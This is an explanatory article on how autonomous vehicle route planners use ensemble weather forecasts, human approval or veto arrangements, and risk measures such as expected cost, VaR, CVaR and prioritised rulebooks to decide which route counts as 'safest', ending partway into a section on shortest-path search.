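# Autonomous route and mission planning under weather and hazard uncertainty: what "safest" means and who confirms it

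## What does an autonomous route planner decide, and from what information?

An autonomous route planner, or planner for short, is software that chooses a route for a vehicle, such as a ship, aircraft, road vehicle or planetary rover. It starts from a destination, a description of what the vehicle can do, and information about hazards, which are conditions on the route that can cause harm, such as a storm cell, flood water, high waves or soft sand. The planner compares possible routes and proposes one. A person may or may not have to approve it before the vehicle moves.

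People planned routes long before software did, and at sea they have a written procedure for it. *Guidelines for Voyage Planning* (2000), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, divides the work into appraisal, planning, execution and monitoring. During appraisal, the crew collect charts, tide tables and weather information, check the ship's condition, and identify dangerous areas. They then draw a track from berth to berth, with safe speeds, a minimum depth of water under the keel, and contingency plans such as a port of refuge. The master approves the plan before departure, and the officers on watch check the ship's progress against it. An autonomous planner takes over some or all of these steps.

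### From forecast to route

In an invented example, a small uncrewed boat has to deliver instruments to a station 240 nautical miles to the east within 72 hours. It travels at 5 knots (nautical miles per hour) and runs for 80 hours on a full battery. A storm is moving towards its path.

The planner uses the latest weather forecast and readings from the boat's instruments to build a hazard map, a grid over the sea in which each cell holds an estimate of how dangerous that patch of water will be. The map needs a time axis because the storm and the boat both move, and a cell that is rough on Tuesday may be calm when the boat gets there on Wednesday.

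The planner then generates candidate routes. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this for autonomous vessels. Its planner grows a tree of short straight legs outward from the vessel's position. At sample points along each leg, it queries a risk model, which uses the vessel's heading and arrival time to calculate a score that rises with both the probability and the severity of a collision or grounding. The planner rejects any leg where the score exceeds a set limit at any sample point. Among the chains of legs that reach the goal, it looks for the one with the lowest combined total of distance, turning and accumulated risk. The method has so far been demonstrated in a simulated harbour entry.

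Suppose the search leaves our boat with three options: go straight there now, leave now on a southern detour of 320 nautical miles, or wait in harbour for 36 hours and then go straight there. The planner picks one and the boat carries it out. Replanning means running the whole chain again when something changes, such as when a new forecast arrives or the battery drains faster than expected.

### Routes, missions and steering

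Two of those three options follow the same line on the chart and differ only in departure time, so software that just draws lines cannot tell them apart. Mission planning means deciding when to leave, which task to do first, how much energy to hold in reserve and when to give up and turn back. The resulting mission plan contains these decisions and the route. Steering is a separate job, which keeps the boat on its line against wind and current.

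In the scheme that Gezer and colleagues follow, mission planning covers a whole voyage, path planning and energy management cover minutes, and feedback control corrects the vessel's motion many times a second. Saildrones, the wind-driven uncrewed boats that carry instruments into hurricanes, are an example of this division. According to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, they navigate to prescribed waypoints and adjust for wind and current on their own, while operators in California supervise every boat around the clock.

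Good performance at one level does not make up for a mistake at another. A steering controller can keep a boat within metres of its route even when that route leads into a storm, and a good route is of little use if the boat left harbour with its battery half charged. Gezer and colleagues make a related criticism of several short-timescale control methods, which they say keep a vessel within a set of permitted states without considering how likely an accident is or how bad it would be.

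### Forecasts

The planner uses forecasts for water the boat will not reach for days, and forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the US National Hurricane Center's official Atlantic storm-track forecasts in 2025 missed by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at 120 hours. An AI ensemble from Google DeepMind did slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. A single model can do far worse on a particular storm. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that the main US weather model missed Hurricane Melissa's position by an average of 500 miles at five days, because it kept predicting a turn out to sea that never happened. A planner relying on that model alone would have mapped the hazard in the wrong place.

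The usual remedy is an ensemble forecast, a set of simulations that together give a range of possible weather. Each simulation uses slightly different starting conditions and a slightly altered weather model (European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), *Ensemble weather forecasting*, 2020). ECMWF's current ensemble has 50 altered members and one unaltered control, runs four times a day and produces forecasts up to 15 days ahead (ECMWF, *Medium Range Ensemble*).

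To get a probability, one counts. If 34% of the members exceed some threshold, then ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* takes the probability of exceeding it to be 34%. For the boat, the planner can take each of the 51 members in turn, move the boat along a candidate route hour by hour, and check whether it meets gale-force wind (34 knots or more) anywhere on the way. Suppose the count comes out like this:

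| Option | Arrival | Battery left on arrival | Members with a gale on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, leaving now | 48 hours | 32 hours | 17 of 51 (33%) |
| Southern detour, leaving now | 64 hours | 16 hours | 3 of 51 (6%) |
| Direct, leaving in 36 hours | 84 hours | 32 hours | 0 of 51 |

Combining the probabilities from each cell of a hazard map generally doesn't give the right probability for a whole route, because the result depends on how the hazards in those cells are linked. ECMWF gives the example of an event with a 40% chance in one period and a 20% chance in the next. The chance of it happening at least once is 52% if the two periods are independent, but it can be anywhere from 40% to 60% depending on how they are linked. Counting the ensemble members in which the event occurs at any point across both periods accounts for the link without any assumption about it. The same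 reasoning applies to the successive legs of a route.

The event in the last row can still happen despite the zero, because with so few members the ensemble can miss it. ECMWF suggests that 1 or 2% may be a fairer figure. A planner also should not read a trend into successive forecasts. If the forecast probability of a gale rises from 10% to 20% to 30% over three days, that does not mean it will reach 40%, and ECMWF's general advice is to use the latest number as it stands.

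Forecasters can also estimate hazard probabilities from simulated storms. The method behind the National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Wind Speed Probabilities-Based Tropical Cyclone Danger Graphic* generates many alternative tracks and strengths for a storm by sampling the center's forecast errors from the previous five years. For each point on a half-degree grid, it then calculates the fraction of these alternatives that put the point inside 34-knot winds. Mariners get the simplest form of hazard map, a chart with a 5% contour and a 50% contour.

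Before 2016, the National Hurricane Center's tropical cyclone danger graphic used the "1-2-3 rule", which added 100, 200 and 300 nautical miles to the forecast radius of 34-knot winds at one, two and three days ahead. Cobb's *Changes to NHC / TAFB's Tropical Cyclone Danger Graphic* traces these margins to the forecast errors of the 1980s. Average errors had since fallen by more than 60%, so ships following the rule avoided a lot of safe water. A boat that makes 5 knots takes two and a half days to travel 300 nautical miles.

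Planning over an ensemble can also produce a route that is not the fastest under any single forecast. *Optimal mean-time path planning for unmanned underwater vehicles* (2026) looks for the path with the lowest average travel time over a set of ocean-current forecasts. Suppose two forecasts are equally likely. A northern channel takes 8 hours under the first and 20 under the second, a southern channel takes 20 and 8, and a middle passage takes 11 under both. The middle passage has the lowest average time, 11 hours against 14 for either channel, though it is not the fastest under either forecast.

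### Onboard sensing

Onboard sensors detect current conditions, which no forecast can do, but only in the vehicle's immediate surroundings. Twin & Turbine, an aviation magazine, warns that pilots can easily trap themselves by steering around the nearest storm cells while unaware of others behind them. A heavy cell can also absorb all of the radar's energy, leaving an empty shadow on the display where there may be more storm. Software that treated this shadow as clear air could route the aircraft through it. The magazine advises pilots to stay at least 20 nautical miles from any cell that casts such a shadow.

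The weather that makes good sensing most necessary also makes sensing worse. Rain clutters radar, and fog or dust scatters the light that cameras and laser rangefinders depend on. This can cause problems even when the vessel detects every obstacle. In *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026), a simulated vessel met two others in ideal and then in severe weather. Severe weather made its radar estimates of their positions and speeds more uncertain, and its collision-avoidance system switched on repeatedly while they were still outside the collision zone. The vessel swung up to 55° off its heading, compared with 31.5° in ideal weather, and travelled further. This is only one simulated encounter, but a boat with little battery reserve could run short of power this way without coming near anything.

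### How much a person decides

The same planner can work with very different degrees of human involvement. A nine-step scale on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, describes them. At the lower steps, the person plans with help from a computer, which offers alternatives or recommends one. At step 5, the computer carries out its recommendation only if the person approves. At step 6, the person has a limited time to veto the recommendation before the computer goes ahead. From step 7 up, the person can neither approve nor veto the choice, and is at most told about it.

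If the operator doesn't respond, perhaps because they have fallen asleep or the satellite link is down, a boat that needs confirmation (a person's explicit approval) keeps doing what it was doing, while one that only allows a veto sets off.

Each degree of autonomy needs its own safety argument, the reasoned case that a system is safe enough for a particular use, because the risk from the same software depends on how an operator checks its plans. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous route once in 1,000 missions, and an operator who examines such a route recognises the danger four times in five. If the operator must approve every plan, a dangerous route goes ahead once in 5,000 missions. If the operator instead has ten minutes to veto a plan, and looks at the screen in time on 60% of occasions, they stop 48% of the dangerous routes, and one goes ahead about every 1,900 missions. If nobody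 reviews the plan, one goes ahead every 1,000 missions.

The evidence needed to argue that a plan is safe depends on the person's role. When a person plans with aids, the argument depends on whether the aids show the right information and whether the person still plans well while using them. When a person approves the planner's output, the argument needs evidence of how often people reject bad plans. It also has to show that the operator doesn't repeat the planner's mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on the same wrong forecast. When a person can only veto a plan, the argument must also address their attention and the communication links. When nobody is asked, the argument depends entirely on the planner, the operating limits within which it may run, and its fallback states, such as stopping or returning when it cannot safely continue.

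In May 2026 IMO adopted a code for autonomous ships that draws these distinctions. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), it took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The code, included in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), splits navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution. Each function may be autonomous or remotely operated, and its requirements apply only if it is. The master must check and approve a voyage plan, and any change to it, before the navigation system may use it. The code requires no such approval for a swerve to avoid a collision, but people must be able to override the system simply and immediately, so one ship can have two degrees of human involvement at the same time.

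IMO also recognises that the safety case can change even when the software stays the same. If a remote operations centre approved to control one ship takes on a second, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind that approval.

### What "safest" leaves open

Of the boat's three options, waiting has the lowest chance of a gale, but it misses the 72-hour deadline. If gale risk were the only test of safety, never leaving harbour would be safer still. Leaving now on the direct route keeps twice as much battery in reserve as the detour but has more than five times the risk of a gale. The detour meets the deadline and probably avoids the storm, with 16 hours of battery left if the headwinds are worse than forecast.

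Which route is safest depends on what counts as harm, so a forecast alone can't determine it. Saildrone (2023) recounts that in September 2021 its team watched one of its boats approach a category 4 hurricane and didn't try to turn it away, because the purpose of the trip was to get inside the storm. *Risk-Hedged Approach for Re-routing Air Traffic Under Weather Uncertainty* (Sadovsky and Bilimoria, 2016) uses "risk" to mean the risk of disrupting traffic with late route changes. Its method counts each mile as longer the more likely a storm is to block it. A mile with a 60% chance of blockage counts as 2.5 miles, and one 102-mile candidate path counts as about 140. This is a sensible way to plan traffic, but a passenger who heard that the airline had picked the "low-risk" route would probably not realize that "risk" meant disruption to traffic.

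The limits are also choices. *BERS* (2026), a method for routing ships around weather, treats 20 m/s of wind and 7 m waves as soft limits, which a route may exceed at a penalty. Its optimised routes exceeded the wave limit by up to 2.16 m, and the shortest routes by up to 6.17 m. In *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (2026), the same vessel planner can look for the shortest path, the least risky one or a weighted mixture, and mission designers choose which. Gezer and colleagues acknowledge that much of this comes from people. An analyst picks the hazardous events and the grades of severity, the probabilities express a degree of belief, and the risk limit is a design parameter. The risk measure, the rule that turns a range of possible outcomes into one number for ranking routes, is also a choice, and it can change which route ranks first. No row of the boat's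 table can be called "safest" until someone has stated which harms count, how probable each one is and how much delay or battery use is acceptable to avoid it.

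## What does "safest" mean as a mathematical objective?

To rank plans, a planner must assign a cost to each possible outcome of each plan. The outcome is unknown before departure, so a plan's cost is a random variable, usually written Z, with a value and a probability for each possible outcome. With an ensemble forecast, each member gives one outcome and therefore one cost.

The costs have to share a unit. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) uses money, which puts fuel, delay, wear and crashes on one scale. Somebody then has to decide what an hour's delay or a lost boat is worth, and a price on an injury is much harder to defend than a price on a hull.

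Suppose an uncrewed boat has a 50-member ensemble and four possible plans, with costs in thousands of dollars:

| Plan | Usual cost | Cost when things go badly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 47 members | 100 in 3 members (storm damage) |
| B | 12 in 49 members | 600 in 1 member (boat lost) |
| C | 30 in 49 members | 80 in 1 member (long detour, no damage) |
| D, wait in port | 50 in all 50 members | none |

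Each member has a 2% probability, so A has a 6% chance of damage and B has a 2% chance of losing the boat. A risk measure, written ρ(Z), reduces each row to one number.

### Five rules for the same four plans

The expected cost is the average over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

E[Z] = sum over all outcomes ω of P(ω) × Z(ω)

For plan A this is (47 × 10 + 3 × 100) / 50 = 15.4. B comes to 23.76, C to 31 and D to 50, so A is the best plan under this rule. *Optimal mean-time path planning for unmanned underwater vehicles* uses the same rule with travel time as the cost. The rule makes most sense for an operator who runs many similar trips and can tolerate an occasional bad one. Majumdar and Pavone question relying on the average for safety, asking whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the car does not crash on average.

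The worst case is the highest cost in any outcome:

WC(Z) = max over all outcomes ω of Z(ω)

Now D ranks first with 50, ahead of C (80), A (100) and B (600). In practice, "any outcome" means any outcome the planner simulated, so adding a fifty-first member could change the ranking. *RCSP* (2026), a planner for robots among moving obstacles, avoids using the worst case partly because a single bad sample can make the robot brake, hesitate or take a long detour when most plausible futures are safe.

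Value at risk (VaR) looks at a chosen point in the range of costs. For a tail share α, such as 10%, it is

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P[Z > z] ≤ α }

or, in words, the smallest amount that the cost has at most an α chance of exceeding. At 10%, A has a VaR of 10, because only 6% of its members cost more than that. B has 12, C has 30 and D has 50. At 5%, A jumps to 100 and B wins with 12. B would still have 12 if losing the boat cost 600 million dollars, since VaR takes no account of how bad things get beyond its cut-off.

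A chance constraint sets a ceiling δ on the probability of a stated bad event:

P[bad event] ≤ δ

A chance constraint only separates plans that pass from plans that fail, so the planner needs a second rule to choose among those that pass, commonly the lowest expected cost. If the bad event is "damage or loss" and the ceiling is 5%, A fails at 6% and the other three pass. Of those, B has the lowest expected cost, 23.76. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these measures, explains that a limit on VaR is a chance constraint in another form: requiring the VaR at 5% to stay below some cost is the same as requiring at most a 5% chance of exceeding that cost. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for harm that comes in degrees. The harm here does come in degrees, and the constraint rejects a plan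 with a 6% chance of a repair bill but accepts one with a 2% chance of losing the boat.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share α of cases. Its usual formula is

CVaR_α(Z) = min over s of { s + E[max(Z − s, 0)] / α }

With 50 members and α = 10%, the worst share is five members. For C, their costs are 80, 30, 30, 30 and 30, which average 40. The formula gives the same result. At s = 30, the cost exceeds s by 50 in one of the 50 members, so the expected excess is 1. Dividing by 0.1 gives 10, and adding s gives 40. The five worst members average 64 for A, 129.6 for B and 50 for D, so C has the lowest average.

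| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 15.4 | 23.76 | 31 | 50 | A |
| Lowest expected cost with at most a 5% chance of damage or loss | fails | 23.76 | 31 | 50 | B |
| VaR, 10% tail | 10 | 12 | 30 | 50 | A |
| VaR, 5% tail | 100 | 12 | 30 | 50 | B |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 64 | 129.6 | 40 | 50 | C |
| Worst case | 100 | 600 | 80 | 50 | D |

Every row uses the same forecasts and costs, yet each of the four plans ranks first in at least one row. Software could therefore label any of the four "safest" and be correct under its own definition.

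The choice of α matters as much as the choice of measure. CVaR equals the expected cost at α = 100% and approaches the worst case as α shrinks. In this example, A has the lowest CVaR when α is above 22%, C when α is between 5% and 22%, and D when α is below 5%. B never has the lowest CVaR.

### Four plans for a Mars rover

Lamarre and Kelly (2025), in *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs*, found the same kind of switching in a simulated drive across Jezero Crater on Mars, using real orbital images and hypothetical figures for how rocky each stretch is. The rover can cross an area of uncertain terrain or take a long detour over known terrain. On easy ground, its software drives it 150 metres per sol (a Martian day). If the terrain is too difficult for the software, people on Earth have to direct each drive, and progress falls to 20 metres per sol. Each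 plan specifies what to do if a stretch turns out to be difficult.

Lamarre and Kelly computed the best plan for each of four values of α and then scored all four plans at every value. The results are in sols:

| Plan with the lowest | Average of all cases | Average of worst 30% | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time | 27.38 | 33.60 | 38.04 | 51.37 |
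| CVaR, worst 30% | 27.74 | 32.74 | 36.30 | 44.61 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 28.03 | 32.84 | 36.28 | 40.64 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 38.75 | 38.75 | 38.75 | 38.75 |

The plans differ greatly in how much they lengthen the average trip for each sol they take off the worst trips. Moving from the first plan to the third adds 0.65 sols to the average trip and takes nearly 11 sols off the worst tenth of trips. Moving from the third to the fourth, which takes the long way round from the start, adds almost 11 sols to the average and takes less than 2 more off the worst tenth. An operator who saw only the plan for the chosen α would not know that a slightly different α gave a much better trade-off.

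The second plan begins with a short drive in the wrong direction to look at ground that resembles the terrain ahead. The planner includes this detour, without being told to gather information, because what the rover finds there changes the odds for the other stretches. The second plan's worst outcome is longer than the first's but much less likely, so a planner that compared only worst cases would have chosen the first plan.

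### Six axioms for a sensible measure

With so many measures available, one way to narrow the choice is to ask what any sensible measure ought to do. Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit some money before the robot may operate. The deposit has to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover whatever costs arise, and its size is ρ(Z), the agency's assessment of the risk. They propose six axioms:

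| Axiom | Formula | What it means for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A robot that never costs more than another never needs a larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain extra fee of c adds exactly c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together never need more than their two separate deposits |
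| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | Two robots that always do badly at the same time get no discount |
| Law invariance | If Z and Z′ have the same distribution, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | Only the costs and their probabilities matter, whatever event causes them |

Expected cost, worst case and CVaR satisfy all six. The approach comes from finance, where measures that satisfy the first four are called coherent. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

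Two counterexamples show what can go wrong without the axioms. The first concerns the mean-variance measure, E[Z] + β × Var[Z], which is popular in robotics and adds a penalty for spread. Suppose that under four equally likely disturbances, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller is better because its cost is lower in one case and the same in the others. But with β = 1, the first scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 and the second scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375, where lower is better. The second gets the better score because its higher minimum cost narrows the spread. This violates monotonicity, and mean-variance satisfies only one of the six axioms, law invariance.

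The second counterexample, against VaR, compares two controllers. The first has a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a loss of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. At a tail share of 30%, VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second. Minimizing VaR therefore selects the controller with a 20% chance of catastrophe, because the catastrophe lies entirely within the 30% tail that VaR excludes. CVaR at 30% is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second.

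VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity, so the VaR of a fleet can exceed the sum of its boats' VaRs. Suppose three boats follow plan B in three unrelated storms. Each has a VaR of 12 at 5%, so three separate deposits come to 36. But the chance that at least one boat is lost is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, which is over the cut-off. The VaR for the fleet is therefore 600 + 12 + 12 = 624, nearly all of which an operator would miss by checking the boats one at a time.

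No measure that satisfies all six axioms can rank plan B ahead of plan A. A theorem that Majumdar and Pavone take from finance shows that any such measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α. Plan A has a lower CVaR than plan B at every α, so its weighted average is also lower. An operator who prefers B because of the 5% ceiling must either give up an axiom or say that the figures assigned to the outcomes are wrong, perhaps because the 100 for a damaged boat does not include the danger to other vessels.

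By another theorem, every coherent risk measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of alternative probabilities. For CVaR at 10%, the set contains every reweighting that multiplies no member's probability by more than ten. The most pessimistic reweighting gives the five worst members 20% each and the rest zero, which again yields the average of the worst tenth. CVaR is therefore the expected cost when the forecast's probabilities are wrong in the worst way this limit allows. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this equivalence to train controllers that allow for errors in the model of the environment. They apply the risk measure only to the uncertainty about which model is right, and take a plain average over the randomness within each model. A risk measure doesn't determine how wrong a route's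 probabilities tend to be, so that has to be estimated from evidence.

Majumdar and Pavone are confident that four of their six axioms apply to any robot, but they have doubts about the two on diversification, subadditivity and comonotone additivity. Those two make sense when two robots or two tasks can be run either together or separately. A humanoid robot might have one cost for leaning too far and another for looking in the wrong direction. It can't incur one without the other, so it's unclear what a separate deposit for each would mean. Majumdar and Pavone leave open whether such cases need different axioms.

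The same doubt applies to a single voyage, because its delay and hull damage both come from the same route and weather. The axioms fit a fleet well. I also doubt positive homogeneity, which they justify as a change of units. Quoting a cost in cents instead of dollars changes only the units, but losing a hundred times as much money could bankrupt the owner.

### Judging a plan before and after departure

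A planner that replans during a voyage will assess the same plan more than once. A risk measure is time-consistent if, whenever one plan looks less risky than another in every situation that could arise at a later stage, that plan also looks less risky now. CVaR of the total cost is not time-consistent, even though it satisfies all six axioms.

Suppose an operator accepts a plan only if the average loss over its worst 10% of outcomes is at most 50. The boat will sail to a headland, with negligible loss, and then find out whether a storm front has passed. There is a 50% chance that it has. If it hasn't, the boat shelters, with a certain loss of 50. If it has, the boat carries on, with a 95% chance of a loss of 10 and a 5% chance of a loss of 90. At the headland the plan is acceptable in both cases, because the loss from sheltering is 50 and the worst 10% of outcomes from carrying on average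 (5 × 90 + 5 × 10) / 10 = 50. Before the boat leaves the harbour, however, the possible losses are 90 with a probability of 2.5%, 50 with 50% and 10 with 47.5%. The worst 10% consists of all the 90s and some of the 50s, and averages (2.5 × 90 + 7.5 × 50) / 10 = 60. The planner therefore rejects the voyage at the harbour, even though the plan would be acceptable in both situations the boat could meet at the headland.

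Majumdar and Pavone give such an example, with a limit of zero and the worst two-thirds of cases. They warn that inconsistent measures can also lead a robot to seek losses, or to declare a problem solvable within a risk limit when no outcome meets that limit.

The inconsistency can also run the other way. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which a process moves up or down twice and costs 100 if the two moves differ. The probability of an up move is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the risk measure uses whichever gives the higher expected cost. At the start, both give a 48% chance that the moves will differ, so the risk is 48 and the gamble looks better than a certain cost of 50. After an up move, the measure uses a probability of 0.6 for a down move, and after a down move it uses 0.6 for an up move. The risk is then 60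 whichever way the first move went, and a planner that turned down the certain cost of 50 would now prefer it.

The standard repair is to assess risk one stage at a time, working backwards. The planner applies a risk measure to the last stage, adds the result to the cost of the stage before, applies the measure again, and so on back to the start:

ρ₀ = Z₀ + ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂ + …))

At the headland both branches have a risk of 50, so the compounded risk from the harbour is also 50 and the planner accepts. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this compounded form for decisions made in stages, and note that under mild conditions every time-consistent measure has this form. They also admit that the compounded risk is hard to interpret.

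The compounded version can also be extremely cautious. Suppose a voyage has two successive legs, each with an independent 10% chance of going badly, and the boat loses 100 only if both do. The loss has a 1% probability, so the average over the worst 10% of voyages is 10. The compounded version takes the worst 10% of outcomes for the second leg, then the worst 10% for the first, and gives 100. An operator told only that the planner "uses CVaR at 10%" could not tell which of the two figures it had used.

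Lamarre and Kelly keep CVaR of the total for this reason and accept a harder search. The best next move can depend on how much time the rover has already spent, so a planner can't solve each stage once and reuse the answer. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines a method of splitting the problem into stages that sometimes misses the best plan, and recommends training a separate policy for each level of risk. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts with a given policy and, under a technical assumption, constructs stage-by-stage measures for which that policy is time-consistent. An operator would still need someone to explain what those measures mean.

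A planner with a simple probability limit has a related problem. In an example from *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (2017), a robot follows a path with a collision probability just under 0.3. After passing the first obstacle, it replans with the same limit on the remaining path. Each path is within the limit, but the whole run has a collision probability of about 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. The limit has to cover the whole mission, and each replan has to count the risk the robot has already taken.

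### Putting the harms in order

Everything so far turns all harms into one cost. The alternative is to rank the harms and refuse to trade a serious one for any amount of a minor one. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, develops this for driverless cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, in which some rules may be equal or impossible to compare. Each rule r scores how badly a trajectory (the planned path and speed of the car) violates it. Each also has its own risk measure ρᵣ and its own threshold γᵣ, and what counts is the excess:

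excess risk under rule r = max { ρᵣ − γᵣ, 0 }

One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule under which it has more excess risk, it has less under a higher-priority rule. Wongpiromsarn calls a trajectory safe when it has no excess risk under any rule. Without the threshold, the top rule would always override the others, and even the smallest reduction in the probability of a collision would justify any delay.

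In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. It can keep its speed, slow gently, brake hard to a stop, or keep its speed and move a metre sideways. Avoiding collisions has the highest priority, then keeping to the lane, with traffic flow and passenger comfort below both. The size of the violation in a collision is the square of the impact speed. Some pedestrians take slowing as an invitation to cross, so if the car brakes gently, the chance that someone steps out is 1% instead of 0.1%, but the violation if the car hits them is 175 instead of 225.

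On expected violation, keeping speed (0.225) therefore beats slowing gently (1.75), and on the worst case slowing gently wins. Braking hard and moving sideways both score zero on collisions. If the top rule tolerates a 0.1% chance of a collision, keeping speed is the best choice, because it breaks no other rule. With a stricter limit, the car should brake hard or move sideways, depending on whether the second rule tolerates a metre's departure from the lane. Slowing gently comes out best if the top rule uses the worst case with a threshold of at least 175 and below 225. Wongpiromsarn concludes that there is no universally best trajectory. (Anyone comparing the papers should check their notation: Wongpiromsarn's α is the share of cases below the cut-off, so a CVaR at 0.9 there is a CVaR at 0.1 in Majumdar and Pavone.)

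A rulebook for the boat could first limit the probability of losing it to 1%, then limit the probability of damage to 10%, and then minimize expected cost. B fails the first rule. The other plans pass both limits, so the planner chooses A, which has the lowest expected cost among them. If the damage limit falls to 5%, A fails and the planner chooses C. Under this rulebook, the planner never chooses a plan that might sink the boat to avoid one that might dent it, as it can under the single 5% ceiling on "damage or loss".

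The advantage of a rulebook is that an operator can see which rule decided between plans. With a weighted total, it is hard to tell whether a plan ranked first because it was less dangerous or because it saved fuel. But somebody still has to choose a measure and a threshold for every rule, and a tiny excess under a higher-priority rule outweighs even an enormous saving under a lower one. If several plans are safe, the rulebook ranks them equally, so it doesn't identify a single "safest" plan.

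A rulebook also can't account for a harm that nobody listed. An incident in Romania prompted Wongpiromsarn's example: a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road. The simplified example has no oncoming traffic, so the only penalty for moving sideways is for leaving the lane.

### Why the lowest chance of harm keeps the boat in port

Choosing the plan with the lowest probability of harm ignores the cost of waiting. Among the four plans, C and D tie at zero, but C's zero is only a count of ensemble members, and the real chance is higher. Once the planner allows for that, it chooses D, and it would do so even if waiting cost 5 million dollars. Majumdar and Pavone make the same point with the example of a car that would never leave the garage because its only goal is never to crash.

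Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, proposes setting a ceiling on the probability of failure instead of minimising it, then finding the policy with the lowest expected cost under that ceiling. The best policy may choose randomly between plans. With the 5% ceiling, the boat's planner could choose A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. The overall chance of damage or loss would be 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 2% = 5%, and the expected cost would be 17.49, compared with 23.76 for always choosing B.

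This might be reasonable over a large fleet. But an operator asked to approve one voyage would, three times out of four, be shown a plan with a 6% chance of harm. The 5% limit would hold only as an average over the random choice of plan. Whoever sets a ceiling therefore has to say whether it applies to each voyage or to the average of many.

All of these schemes need a penalty for waiting. In the example, D's cost of 50 is a value someone assigned to the delay. With a penalty of zero, D would win under every rule. It has the lowest expected cost at any penalty below 15.4, the lowest CVaR (worst 10%) below 40, and the best worst case below 80. The planner's apparent caution may therefore depend more on the delay penalty than on the forecast.

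Caution can lead to injury or death when it delays help. Akella and colleagues describe a rescue robot that must choose between taking a route on which it might get stuck and searching for a better one while the victim's condition gets worse. *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival* (Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues, 2023) examines drones in Sweden that carry defibrillators to people with suspected cardiac arrest. The drones could not fly in rain or in winds of 8 metres per second or more. Of 211 alerts, 139 ended without a take-off, and bad weather accounted for 26% of those, or about 36 alerts. In the 55 cases where a drone delivered a defibrillator and both arrival times were known, the drone arrived before the ambulance 37 times, by a median of 3 minutes 14 seconds. *Deployment, dispatch, and delivery* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review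 of such schemes, reports that the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for each minute that defibrillation is delayed beyond the first four.

Most of those minutes made no difference to the patient. Many alerts were not for treatable cardiac arrests, bystanders attached only six of the defibrillators that arrived first, and one patient shocked by a drone-delivered defibrillator was alive after 30 days. One survivor from 72 flights would suggest about half a survivor from the 36 flights that the weather prevented, though an estimate based on one patient could be far off. A planner that counted only the harm a drone can do by flying would instead record the loss from those 36 flights as zero.

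Delay also adds up when a planner decides repeatedly. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes robots that stop moving while their planners keep working. This happens when two routes look almost equally good and committing to either carries a small internal penalty, so waiting one more step scores slightly better. The comparison is the same at the next step, and the robot stays where it is. The boat's planner could do this in port if it penalized the risks of each departure but not another hour of waiting.

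## How does a planner find a route within a risk limit?

The boat in the last section had four plans, few enough to list in a table. On a map, a boat that can go straight, bear left or bear right at each of 20 steps has about 3.5 billion possible routes. The planner needs a method that finds a good route without scoring them all, and the route must keep the risk of the whole trip within the limit.

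### Shortest paths on a hazard map

The simplest method treats danger as extra distance. The planner gives each cell of the hazard map a penalty per mile, higher where the danger is greater. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total penalty by working outward from the start. In each round it takes the remaining cell with the lowest total, adds the penalty for one step to each neighbour, and keeps the new total if it is lower than the neighbour's old one. Once the destination has the lowest total of the remaining cells, no path on that map has a lower one. A common variant, A*, adds an optimistic estimate of the remaining penalty, so the search spends less time on cells that lead away from the goal.

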